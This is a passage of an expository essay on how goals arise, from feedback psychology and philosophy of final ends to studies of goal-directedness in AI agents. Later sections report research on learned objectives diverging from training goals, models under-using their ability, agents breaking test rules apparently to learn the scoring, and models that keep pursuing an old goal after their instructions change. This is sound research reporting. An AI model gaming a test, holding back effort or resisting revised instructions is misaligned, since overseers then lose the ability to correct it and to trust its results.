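More confidence can also help. If the student thinks an hour of study will gain her only half a mark, she will expect to need 60 hours to get from 50 to 80, and she may well give up. A little more confidence in her ability to learn would get her started. A 2008 study by Vancouver and colleagues, in which people had to click on squares moving around a screen, supported a model in which people who lack confidence put in little effort, those with just enough put in the most, and effort falls again as confidence rises further.

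Bandura and Vancouver largely agree about goals. Both expect confident people to accept harder goals, and harder goals to improve performance. Vancouver found both effects in his 2001 experiments. The studies of confidence therefore support a feedback account of how hard people work towards a goal they have accepted, but they don't show that feedback explains why people accept it.

Vancouver, Weinhardt and Schmidt (2010) went further in *A Formal, Computational Theory of Multiple-Goal Pursuit*, with a model that combines choosing between goals and working towards them. They wanted to explain an earlier experiment in which people divided their time between two tasks. A simple calculation shows how feedback could help with such a choice. Suppose a student has two essays to finish, one six pages short and the other three, and gives each a priority equal to the missing pages multiplied by the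 chance of finishing. With a week left she can finish both, so the priorities are 6 and 3, and she works on the longer job first. With an hour left, the chances might be 10% and 60%, which makes the priorities 0.6 and 1.8, so she switches to the shorter one. Feedback loops can therefore select which goal to pursue now, provided that something else has already determined which essays matter.

### The Mind in the Wheel

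Feedback psychology attracted new interest in 2025, when the pseudonymous blog Slime Mold Time Mold published a series of essays called *The Mind in the Wheel*. *The Mind in the Wheel* proposed that the mind consists largely of control systems, which it called governors after the device on Watt's steam engine. Each governor keeps one thing, such as food, warmth or the company of other people, near its target. We feel its error as an emotion, a word the essays used broadly enough to include hunger and thirst. The governors compete to determine what the person does next, and happiness comes from correcting an error.

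The series deals with the regress by ending the hierarchy early. Powers built up nine levels, ending with principles and system concepts, while the series seeks a list of basic drives, much as chemists once looked for a list of elements. This approach resembles Simon's account of drives that interrupt whatever a person is doing, and it has the same strengths. It explains why someone switches goals without assuming that she chose to be hungry, and it attributes differences in personality partly to the strength of each governor.

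How much it explains depends on the list of drives. A short list that researchers could confirm independently, for example by finding the part of the brain responsible for each drive, would be a discovery, but nobody has a complete one yet. If a theorist can add a drive for music when a boy comes to love the piano, and another for politics when a woman goes on hunger strike, the list will grow to match whatever people do.

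### Does active inference remove the regress?

In active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, predictions serve as reference values. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense, and it can reduce a prediction error either by changing the prediction or by acting to make it come true. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and the reflexes move the arm until the sensations match.

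For longer plans, the theory gives each plan a score called expected free energy and favours plans with low scores. One part of the score measures how uncertain the agent's observations would leave it about the state of the world, and this part encourages the agent to look for information. The other part, often called risk, measures how far the outcomes expected under the plan differ from the outcomes the agent prefers. For each outcome, let q be its probability under the plan and p its probability in the agent's preferred distribution. Then

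risk = the sum, over all outcomes, of q × ln(q/p)

Suppose a man in a cold cabin can light a fire or do nothing. With a fire he has a 90% chance of being warm, and without one a 20% chance. He can feel whether he is warm, so we can ignore the first part of the score. His preferences give warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1. Lighting the fire has a risk of zero, because the expected outcomes match the preferred ones. Doing nothing has a risk of 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36, so he lights the fire.

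If his preferences are reversed, so that warmth has a probability of 0.1 and cold 0.9, lighting the fire has a risk of about 1.76 and doing nothing has a risk of about 0.04. By the same calculation, he now stays in the cold. Nothing in the mathematics favours warmth over cold, just as nothing in the equation for the heated room favours 20 °C over 12 °C.

So active inference moves the regress into the prior preferences, the probabilities that describe what the agent expects, and in this sense wants, to experience. Its supporters can reply that these preferences are not arbitrary, because evolution shapes them. A fish that did not expect to be in water, and act to stay there, would soon die, so the creatures that survive have preferences that roughly suit the conditions in which they can live. This is a good explanation of why we prefer warmth, but it is nearly the same one Powers gave when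 he appealed to bodily quantities with inherited targets.

The theory does help explain subgoals. Because a plan's score includes uncertainty, an agent may switch on a light or open a cupboard just to find out what is there, without being given the goal of looking. In some versions, the agent also learns to prefer what it has often observed. This could explain how years of practice made a boy fond of the piano, but by the same rule he should have become just as fond of the traffic he heard outside his window.

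## Can an agent choose its ultimate ends?

The boy who took up the piano to earn a bicycle acquired a new final end when he came to love playing, but he never chose to love it. It is hard to see how anyone could choose a final end. Suppose Kate, who is about to leave school, wants to devote herself to something for its own sake and picks medicine over music. If she picks it because she will do more good as a doctor, doing good seems to be her real end, and medicine only a means to it. If she has no such standard and tosses a coin, the choice seems arbitrary and hardly hers.

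The same dilemma applies to feedback systems. The top loops in Powers's hierarchy still need targets, and Ashby's homeostat kept or rejected its random settings by a standard that it could not change.

### Reason and the ends it serves

Many philosophers accept the dilemma. On the view associated with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, reason works out how to get what we want, but our wants come from somewhere else. In *Choosing Ends* (2008, revised from a 1994 paper), the philosopher David Schmidtz quotes Bertrand Russell's statement that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". Decision theory usually takes the same view. Resnik, a textbook writer, said that the theory makes no moral or rational distinction between wanting to be a missionary and wanting to be a sadist.

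The Humean view allows final ends to change. Habit or affection can give Kate new ones at any age, and if she learns that surgeons spend most of their time on paperwork, she may stop wanting to be one. The view rules out only that reasoning could produce a final end without help from something she already wants. It also fits well with a mechanical account of the mind. We can use the equation for the heated room to work out how to reach the temperature on the dial, but not to decide what that temperature should be.

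But people criticise their ends as well as their means. Schmidtz observes that few of us are entirely satisfied with the ends we have, which we couldn't explain if reason had to take them all as given. A Humean can reply that Kate criticises one end in light of another, for example when she decides that her love of gambling is bad for her children. That is probably what usually happens, but it still leaves her with no way to judge the ends she uses to judge the rest.

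### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons differ from other creatures because they favour some of their own desires over others. According to course notes from Pomona College, he defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a certain first-order desire to move one to act. For example, a doctor might want to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients, but not want the craving to make him take the drug. He would then have a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

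Frankfurt compared two addicts. One craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving, so when he takes the drug he acts against the will he wants to have. The other craves it just as much but has never considered whether he wants to act on the craving. Frankfurt called a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton, and he included small children and all non-human animals. The 1986 version of Soar would probably be a wanton too, because it could have preferences about states and operators but not about goals. Its programmers chose that limit, though, and someone could write a program that ranks its own drives and strengthens the ones it ranks highest.

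The obvious difficulty is explaining why a second-order desire should be decisive. If a person must endorse it through a third-order desire, she must endorse that one through a fourth, and so on. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that Frankfurt had stopped at the second order only by refusing to go higher. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, traces Frankfurt's attempts to answer this. In 1988 Frankfurt compared a person reviewing her desires to someone checking a sum, who can stop without being arbitrary once she has got the same answer each time and has no reason to expect a different one. In 1992 he added that a person has reached this point when her mind as a whole has no tendency to change its condition. He called this state satisfaction. Peeters grants that these replies end the regress, but thinks that the first requires obsessive self-control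 and the second requires too little of an active person.

A machine can be satisfied in this sense, since the homeostat did not tend to change its settings once it was stable. Being satisfied with an end also doesn't show that the agent chose it. A man whose upbringing has left him wholeheartedly devoted to a tyrant has no inner conflict to resolve, and he reaches the same conclusion each time he re-examines his devotion.

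The philosopher Agnes Callard argues in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration* (2018), that a person cannot create a value by approving of it. Suppose a woman values only family, honesty and comfort. If she asks herself whether comfort matters, she answers as someone who already cares about it. She can ask instead whether a person who cared only about family and honesty should care about comfort too, but she isn't that person, so she can't learn from the answer what she should do. She might also conclude that her values would fit together better if she cared about politics, but she would then only believe that she ought to care, and might be as bored by politics as before.

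### Strawson's regress

Another regress runs backwards through a person's life. Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, built an argument on it that goes roughly as follows:

1. When you act for a reason, what you do depends on how you are, mentally speaking.
2. So to be truly responsible for the act, you must be truly responsible for how you are.
3. For that, you must have consciously chosen to be that way.
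4. You could make such a choice only by principles you already had, such as preferences or ideals.
5. So you must also have chosen those principles, by the light of still earlier ones, and so on without end.

Strawson concludes that true responsibility is impossible because nobody can complete an infinite series of choices. Kate, for example, may have picked medicine because she wants to do good, and she may want to do good because she decided at fourteen to be more like her aunt. But she had admired her aunt since before she could read, so she probably didn't choose that admiration.

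Chance does not help an agent choose her ultimate ends. The philosopher Robert Kane suggested that when someone is torn between duty and desire, the outcome of her effort of will is not determined beforehand, and that people form their own characters through such struggles. Strawson asked why a person whose character improved this way would be anything more than lucky.

Galen Strawson used "true responsibility" to mean the kind that would make it at least intelligible for people to deserve eternal punishment in hell or eternal bliss in heaven. He accepted that people can change themselves, sometimes deliberately, but denied that they can be ultimately responsible for the result. Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do, set a much lower standard, which is roughly that a person acts without compulsion. Robert Hartman, in *Constitutive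 Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, calls Strawson's argument unpersuasive and unsound, and points out that our ordinary ideas about responsibility partly support and partly contradict the demand that we create ourselves.

The argument matters for the comparison between people and machines because it applies to anything that acts on principles, whether it is made of nerves or circuits. If setting a final end required an agent to have chosen every principle behind the choice, neither thermostats nor people could do it. Anyone who says that people differ from control loops because people choose their own ends must therefore mean a weaker kind of choice.

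### Choosing an end in order to have one

Schmidtz describes a weaker kind, using the example of Kate. As a teenager she has no idea what to do with her life, but she wants to settle on a career and have the goals that come with one. He calls settling on a career a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery. One achieves a maieutic end by acquiring other ends, as Kate does when she decides to become a surgeon.

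Schmidtz argues that the reasons for choosing an end can differ from the reasons for pursuing it, so surgery need not be merely Kate's means to having a career. If she had become a surgeon for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to continue. But her wish to settle on a career ends once she has settled on one, and she still wants to be a surgeon. Similarly, Schmidtz says that he may have nurtured his love of writing because it would help him get a university job, but that he could still want to write after he retired.

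This also fits the pianist. He did not choose his new end, but Schmidtz would still call it rational in a sense if acquiring it served a purpose he had at the time, such as having something to live for.

A machine could have maieutic ends, though Soar would need a new rule. When Soar drops a goal, it also drops every goal that depended on it. The new rule would make an exception for a goal such as "have a long-term project", so that when the program adopted a project, it would cross that goal off and keep the project. This would reproduce the logic of Kate's choice but not her devotion, which Schmidtz thinks usually grows by habit over years, as love for a particular person does.

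Kate also needs a reason to prefer surgery to, say, jazz guitar. Schmidtz suggests that she ask how much each would give her to live for and whether she would be good at it. The work should also be hard enough to absorb her without overwhelming her. People who build model ships would lose interest if a ship took only a moment to assemble. These standards rest on ends that she never chose, such as wanting to be competent. If they don't settle the matter, she may have to pick something and hope to grow into it. A man who can't decide between several cars is in a similar position, since at some point he is better off buying one than continuing to deliberate. Schmidtz therefore accepts both parts of the dilemma. People choose final ends partly by standards they did not choose and partly without a decisive reason, and he thinks the result can be perfectly rational.

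He then asks what justifies wanting something to live for, and his most ambitious answer returns to its starting point, survival. We start with a biological drive to survive. Having something to live for strengthens the will to survive, so we have a reason to look for it. Once we have found it, we have a new reason to survive. Someone who lives for surgery, for example, must stay alive to practise it. He compares the original drive to a launching pad, which serves its purpose when it is left behind.

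Every end in this circle has a reason, but many different lives would complete it equally well. Schmidtz imagines a chess grandmaster whose devotion to the game has stunted his ability to care about anything else. He is completely satisfied with his choice because it has made him someone whom chess satisfies. To say that he might have chosen better, we have to look outside the circle and compare how much he has to live for with how much he could have had. The circle also needs a drive to start it. Schmidtz suggests that a desire for happiness, or a desire to avoid boredom, would do as well as the drive to survive, but no one chose any of these drives.

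### Learning to value something

Callard wants to explain a larger change, in which someone comes to care about something whose value they cannot yet see. Callard adapts Strawson's argument into a dilemma about values. If my new values follow from my old ones, I am only working out what I already cared about. If they don't, I acquired them by accident or from other people, so I didn't bring about the change myself.

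Callard answers that a person can have an inkling of a value. Paul Katsafanas (2019), in his *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, uses the names Brad and Jane for two students in a music class who both want a good grade. Brad wouldn't mind getting one without learning to appreciate music, but Jane would refuse any shortcut that did nothing for her appreciation. She can't say what she expects to get from music, and she has to promise herself chocolate to reach the end of a symphony. Callard thinks Jane acts on a special type of reason, a proleptic reason, which reflects both what appeals to her now and the outlook of the person she is trying to become. Jane looks up to her future self and tries to find a way to become her, whereas someone who makes a resolution gives orders to their future self.

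Callard separates what causes Jane's efforts from the standard by which they succeed or fail. Only the standard depends on the later Jane, so the theory avoids the future causes that made scientists distrust teleology before the cyberneticians took it up. Jane's present desires and ideas can cause her efforts. Callard says that nothing prevents an ordinary causal account of how they produce the change, so her theory doesn't rule out a mechanism either.

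Jane's situation is awkward for a simple control loop because she can't yet hear the things she would have to measure. At first her teacher and musical friends do some of the measuring for her, and she relies on them less as her own ear improves.

Katsafanas doubts that any of this requires a special type of reason. He used to detest running but wanted to enjoy it, because it got him outdoors, cleared his mind and gave him a challenge. As he kept at it, running became less gruelling, and he noticed pleasures he had missed, such as his control over his fatigue. In the end he loved running for its own sake. He had sufficient ordinary reasons to run on each of those days, though the reasons changed over time. He also finds it unremarkable that Jane can't fully explain what she is after, since people who argue with a friend often don't understand everything they are trying to achieve.

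He seems to be right about how such changes happen. A programmer could even simulate the process he describes with a few drives whose strengths change with practice. But his account doesn't show whether a change is for the better. Jane will later be glad she learned to love music, and the grandmaster is glad he gave his life to chess, so a later self's approval can't settle the question.

### Agents that generate their own goals

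Researchers have built artificial agents that set their own goals. They call these agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". According to the background in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), early work in this field gave programs an extra reward for finding something new or surprising. Later designs rewarded agents for getting better at goals they had set themselves.

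A typical agent of this sort, for example a robot arm with some blocks, repeats five steps:

1. It picks a goal from those it can represent, such as putting one block on another.
2. It tries to reach the goal for a fixed length of time.
3. It scores the attempt with a test of whether it reached the goal.
4. It learns from the attempt and updates its competence, which is its estimated chance of reaching that goal.
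5. It raises the chance of picking goals on which its competence is changing, and starts again.

The change in competence is called learning progress. Suppose the robot has three goals and picks each in proportion to its recent progress.

| Goal | Competence before | Competence now | Progress | Chance of being next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a block | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5% |
| Stack two blocks | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 95% |
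| Build an arch | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0% |

The progress adds up to 0.21, and 0.20/0.21 is about 95%, so the robot spends nearly all its time on stacking, which it is still learning, and very little on what it can already do or can't do at all. Once it masters stacking, progress there falls to zero and it moves on. If the designers count a fall in competence as well as a rise, it will also go back to skills it is starting to forget. Under a pure version of the rule, the robot would never attempt the arch again, even after learning to stack had brought the arch within reach, so it needs to pick a goal at random now and then.

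The robot can measure its progress on each of three goals, but with a hundred thousand it would not have time to try each one even twice. *MAGELLAN* (2025) addresses this problem in agents built on language models, which predict their own learning progress to choose among many goals.

In these designs someone still has to decide what counts as a possible goal. Matthias Rolf and Minoru Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, asked how an agent that starts with no goals could acquire any. They defined a goal as a set of equally acceptable states of the world that the agent wants to bring about by its own action. In their view, an agent can't learn what to want from statistics about the world, and having a teacher supply the goals would defeat the purpose. They proposed that goals summarise a reward. In one of their experiments, the reward depended only on how visually striking things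 were and specified no task. The system learned from this reward to treat objects as things to reach for and to pick out its own hand.

Rolf and Asada also showed that one can rewrite any reward as the closeness of an outcome to a goal, plus one term for the situation and another for the action. Suppose an agent's reward is its thirst, t, multiplied by the amount it drinks, a. Then

ta = −½(t − a)² + ½t² + ½a²

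The last term rewards drinking more, and an agent that maximises ta will drink as much as it can. We could still say that its goal is to drink exactly as much as it is thirsty, since the first term is highest when a equals t. But this kind of description is always available, as it is with utility, so it tells us little about what the agent is aiming at.

Language models can give an agent goals that nobody has listed in advance. Some researchers hoped that, because the models had learned from so much human writing, they had also learned what people find interesting and could propose worthwhile goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* tested this by comparing models with people directly, and found that the models did not choose goals as people do.

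### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) also left out the scoring rule. They put thirteen copies of an agent called Eko, built on an ordinary AI coding assistant, on a simulated island for thirty hours each. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko could move, jump, and pick up, place and throw things, and it kept a memory in text files. The instructions mentioned no task, and a program prompted Eko to continue whenever it stopped.

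The agents built towers, climbed to the highest points and bowled with the rock. One of them spelled its name in cubes. After throwing the ring too hard and losing it in the ocean, it laid out a heart as a memorial. Another placed eight cubes around a monument and set itself the task of hopping all the way round without touching the ground. A third never stepped onto a raised platform and mostly made pictures, including a butterfly and a sailboat. Some agents occasionally stopped and answered each prompt with a single dot, which one of them described as resting.

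The agents also learned from their time on the island. When Cloos and colleagues later gave them four tasks with measurable results, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time, they generally did better than agents with no experience of the island. Deleting an agent's notes about a technique made it worse at the task that needed it, and deleting a false belief from the notes improved its performance. This is good evidence that the agents were using what they had found out, not just writing stories about it. Some had discovered an effective technique that the island's designers did not know was possible.

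The hopping challenge and the memorial were new goals in the sense that nobody had put them on a list. But the agents' files described Eko as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning. This is close to the desire to avoid boredom that Schmidtz thought could lead a person to look for things to live for. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without the description and with a shorter prompt, but those agents still used a language model that had learned from people who go bowling and build memorials. How such training affects a model's goals is a separate question.

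One could test whether any of Eko's activities had become a final end by borrowing the reasoning about Kate and prestige. After twenty hours, someone could replace the description in the picture-making agent's files with one of an agent that dislikes art, and leave its memories alone. If it stopped making pictures, it had probably made them only to act out the original description. If it carried on, that would be some evidence of attachment, though it might only be continuing the pattern in its own notes.

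### Do people differ in kind?

An agent that follows learning progress can have goals that surprise its designers, but the rule for preferring one goal to another stays as they wrote it. The rule partly accounts for what people do. It resembles the wish for a challenge of the right size that Schmidtz finds in people who build model ships, and it could explain why a boy who was learning the piano kept turning to harder pieces. It can't explain why he still plays thirty years later if he has stopped improving. His competence stays at 0.95, so under the rule he would have zero probability of choosing the piano and would take up something he could still improve at, such as the cello.

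People have unchosen standards too, including hunger, curiosity and the wish to be good at things. But they have more of them than the robot does, and can use some to judge others. A woman can decide that her restlessness makes her a bad friend and spend years learning to sit still. Philosophers often compare a person to a boat that its sailors have to rebuild at sea, replacing each plank while they stand on the others. Callard adds that a rowing boat could become a warship in this way. The robot can't revise all of its standards like this. Its rule isn't among the goals it can pick, so it can't consider whether learning progress is worth having.

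That difference is large but seems to be one of degree. Engineers could add a process that revises the rule, and that process would need a standard for good revisions, as the woman did when she put her friends before her restlessness. The role of feeling is less clear. Cloos and colleagues leave open whether Eko enjoys anything, and perhaps nothing can love the piano without enjoying it. If so, a machine without feelings would lack something the pianist has, though he did not choose that either.

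## Do today's AI systems optimise their objectives or choose them?

An engineer who sets the penalties in an optimal controller can look at them later to see what it minimises. Finding out what a trained AI system pursues is much harder. Training adjusts up to billions of numbers until the system scores well, and nobody writes a goal into any of them. If the system then seems to pursue a goal, we have to work out what the goal is and how the system came to have it.

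### Three objectives that can come apart

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained programs to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the programs still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past it to the end of the level.

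The training objective was to get the coin. Someone who watched only the training levels could have explained the programs' behaviour equally well as seeking the coin or as seeking the right-hand end. The second explanation fitted the new levels better, but it is still only an observer's description. A program might represent the end of the level and work out how to get there, or it might have habits that happen to move the character to the right. Only in the first case would it have a learned objective, meaning one that the trained system itself represents and pursues.

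Evan Hubinger and colleagues had described this possibility in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Training searches for network settings that score well. The resulting network may do its own search, comparing possible actions by some standard. That standard has to produce good scores on the training examples, but it can differ from the training objective in ways that don't affect those scores. Similarly, people use contraception even though evolution favoured those of our ancestors who left more descendants.

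In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner makes the related point that a program trained with rewards need not want them. A reward is a number that the training procedure uses to strengthen whatever in the network led to the action, and the network need not represent that number. Similarly, the bicycle got the boy to practise the piano, but it was not what he came to love. Turner's argument does not rule out that some networks learn to pursue reward.

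### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Since we can't read a system's goals directly, researchers have proposed tests for them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the opposite direction to the one it chose 25% of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

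0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time. The two chances swap, so the mouse should choose left. A mouse that finds out about the ice and changes its choice is an agent by this definition. By contrast, a rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

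Kenton and colleagues applied the test to a thermostat. If someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat fails because it will still switch the unit on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooling unit, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The finished program fails because its rule for acting is fixed, while the program together with its training passes. They conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them.

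Marken and Powers in effect ran this test when they reversed the connection between stick and cursor. People and the model with a second loop both passed. The thermostat that redraws its gain at random would also cope with a reversed heater. So a system can pass by repairing its own control, even if somebody else chose its target.

Language models complicate the remark about finished programs because they can change how they act without retraining. Developers normally leave a model's weights fixed while people use it, but after reading a message that a switch now works backwards, the model can use the switch accordingly.

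### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) build on Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system if doing so helps us predict it. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal, with some degree of competence, than by assuming it chooses at random.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal of getting cheese gives that choice a probability of 0.8 each time. The standard way to score a prediction is to take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. On average this comes to

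0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A random prediction scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

As our own example, we can apply MacDermott and colleagues' measure to a thermostat with a single decision, whether to turn the heater on. Suppose the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, and the goal is comfort.

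| Thermostat | Would it adapt if the heater began to cool the room? | How well comfort predicts its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | No | 0.69 |
| Right four times in five | No | 0.19 |
| Wired backwards | No | 0.69 |
| Heater disconnected | No | 0 |
| Redraws its gain after a failure, now settled | Yes | 0.69 |

The ordinary thermostat fails the test by Kenton and colleagues but gets the highest possible score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. The backwards-wired one scores equally well because the measure counts consistent failure as much as consistent success, though MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative score. Scores add up over many decisions, so a thermostat that makes the right choice a thousand times could reach 693. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, which is sensible because a thousand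 correct choices are very unlikely to be an accident. But a high score doesn't mean that the system has a complicated goal or that it chose the goal.

The measure can also score another goal higher than the one that produced the behaviour. In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a grid of 40 squares, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew it off course. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best way to act for a goal area of one square and then for larger areas. The actual goal scored 37.8 when the area was one square but 18.9 when it was four, because an easier goal can be reached in more ways, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at it. For the four-square area, a computer search found another goal that scored 35.4, which rewarded only the nearest part of the area, where the agent always went. An observer relying on the measure would have concluded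 that the agent's goal was narrower than the one its designers had specified.

The result also depends on what the goal may refer to. If it can refer to the system's own actions, any fixed rule of behaviour gets the maximum score, just as any such rule fits some reward. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would not be very informative.

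### Do language models try their hardest?

Someone who plays chess badly may be trying as hard as she can, while a better player wins without much effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort by measuring

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

In one task, the model had three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. To assess the model's ability, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made similar errors and always used the two blocks that seemed tallest.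 If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder's 18 cm and the model's 17 cm, the model would score (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67.

They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the spring of 2025. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In a task that involved building two towers of equal height, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of its five blocks once, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Two of its readings were 0.12 cm apart, although the typical error for blocks of that size is close to 1 cm. Averaging sixteen readings per block would have reduced that error to about 0.25 cm.

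Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. The models ranked similarly across four tasks, and the ranking mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the ranking reflects a fairly stable trait. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its results improved but still fell short of its full ability.

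These models may have been optimising something other than the assigned goal. Just as the optimal heater traded comfort against fuel, a model whose training favoured short answers might accept a lower tower to keep its work short. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such background goals could conflict with the task, and compare them to an animal's need to save energy. Their score measures how far a model falls short of the goal in its instructions, so a careless model and one carefully pursuing a compromise could score the same.

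### Subgoals nobody assigned

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model. They gave it a map written as text and asked it to move one square at a time to a goal.

In one version, the model had to collect a key to open a locked door that blocked the way. It succeeded in all 100 attempts. Getting the key is a subgoal like those the General Problem Solver created when it lacked something it needed. The prompt explained what the key and the door were, so the model didn't need to discover that keys open doors.

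Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. A third version had two equally short paths to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67% of the time, and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same map without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt.

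To see what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The second network identified roughly 70–75% of the squares correctly, and its guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map were correct on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

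That is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. With only four possible moves, some mistakes would match the reconstructed map by chance. The real map also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one. When the researchers altered the internal activity to move the goal or the agent, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer of the model at once. The model clearly stores information about where the goal is, but how it uses that information is less clear. In Newell's terms, the smaller network found something like a description of the desired state, but not a record that the model desires it.

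In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported a more striking case of an unassigned subgoal. AI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken rules, apparently to learn how the test scored them.

### Keeping an assigned goal

An agent that works for a long time also has to keep its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund over several quarters. Each model's standing instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails from colleagues then pushed it towards the opposite goal, in this case profit, without ordering it to change. If a model put 80% of its budget into suitable shares when left alone and 60% when under pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

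All four models drifted from their goals. Their scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 when they were simply told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when they were simply told to minimise emissions. Telling a model that its assigned goal was its only goal reduced drift in every case. With that instruction, the best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stuck to its goal almost perfectly even in the hardest setting.

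Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, most of them from 2025. Over 30 quarters these models showed almost no drift. In a second test, an older model, GPT-4o-mini, ran the fund for 30 quarters and drifted from its goal. A newer model then took over, with the record of everything GPT-4o-mini had done. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued to drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it.

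A room may be too cold because someone has turned down the thermostat or because the heater responds too weakly. A model that names the right goal but invests badly is more like the room with the weak heater. Using "goal drift" for both kinds of failure suggests that the goal has changed, when the model may only be failing to correct the effects of earlier decisions.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether a model would switch to a new goal. After it had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they edited its standing instructions to ask for low emissions instead, without sending a message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Claude that reasons at length usually switched.

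Menon and colleagues don't know whether the models deliberately ignored the new instructions or failed to notice them. Sending a message that points out the change would help distinguish the two. If the model then switched at once, it had probably overlooked the change. If it argued, or agreed to switch but kept buying the same shares, that would be better evidence of attachment to the old goal.

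Resistance to drift isn't always desirable. Menon and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps firmly to its goal may be harder to correct. In a second simulation, they told models to rank patients in an emergency room by whether they had insurance, while critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. They counted a model as drifting if it began to put the sickest patients first, though many people would call that better judgement.

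### Choosing between goals

In another test, Menon and colleagues gave models two contradictory goals and no other pressure. The standing instructions were to pursue profit, while the user asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the standing instructions every time, but the Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did what the user asked.

These models do choose between goals, and different models choose differently. But these choices could come from a simple rule about whose instructions take priority, and developers train models to follow such rules. How a model chose in an explicit conflict also did not predict very well whether it would drift. Qwen3-235B usually obeyed the standing instructions when the conflict was explicit, but drifted when it took over from GPT-4o-mini.

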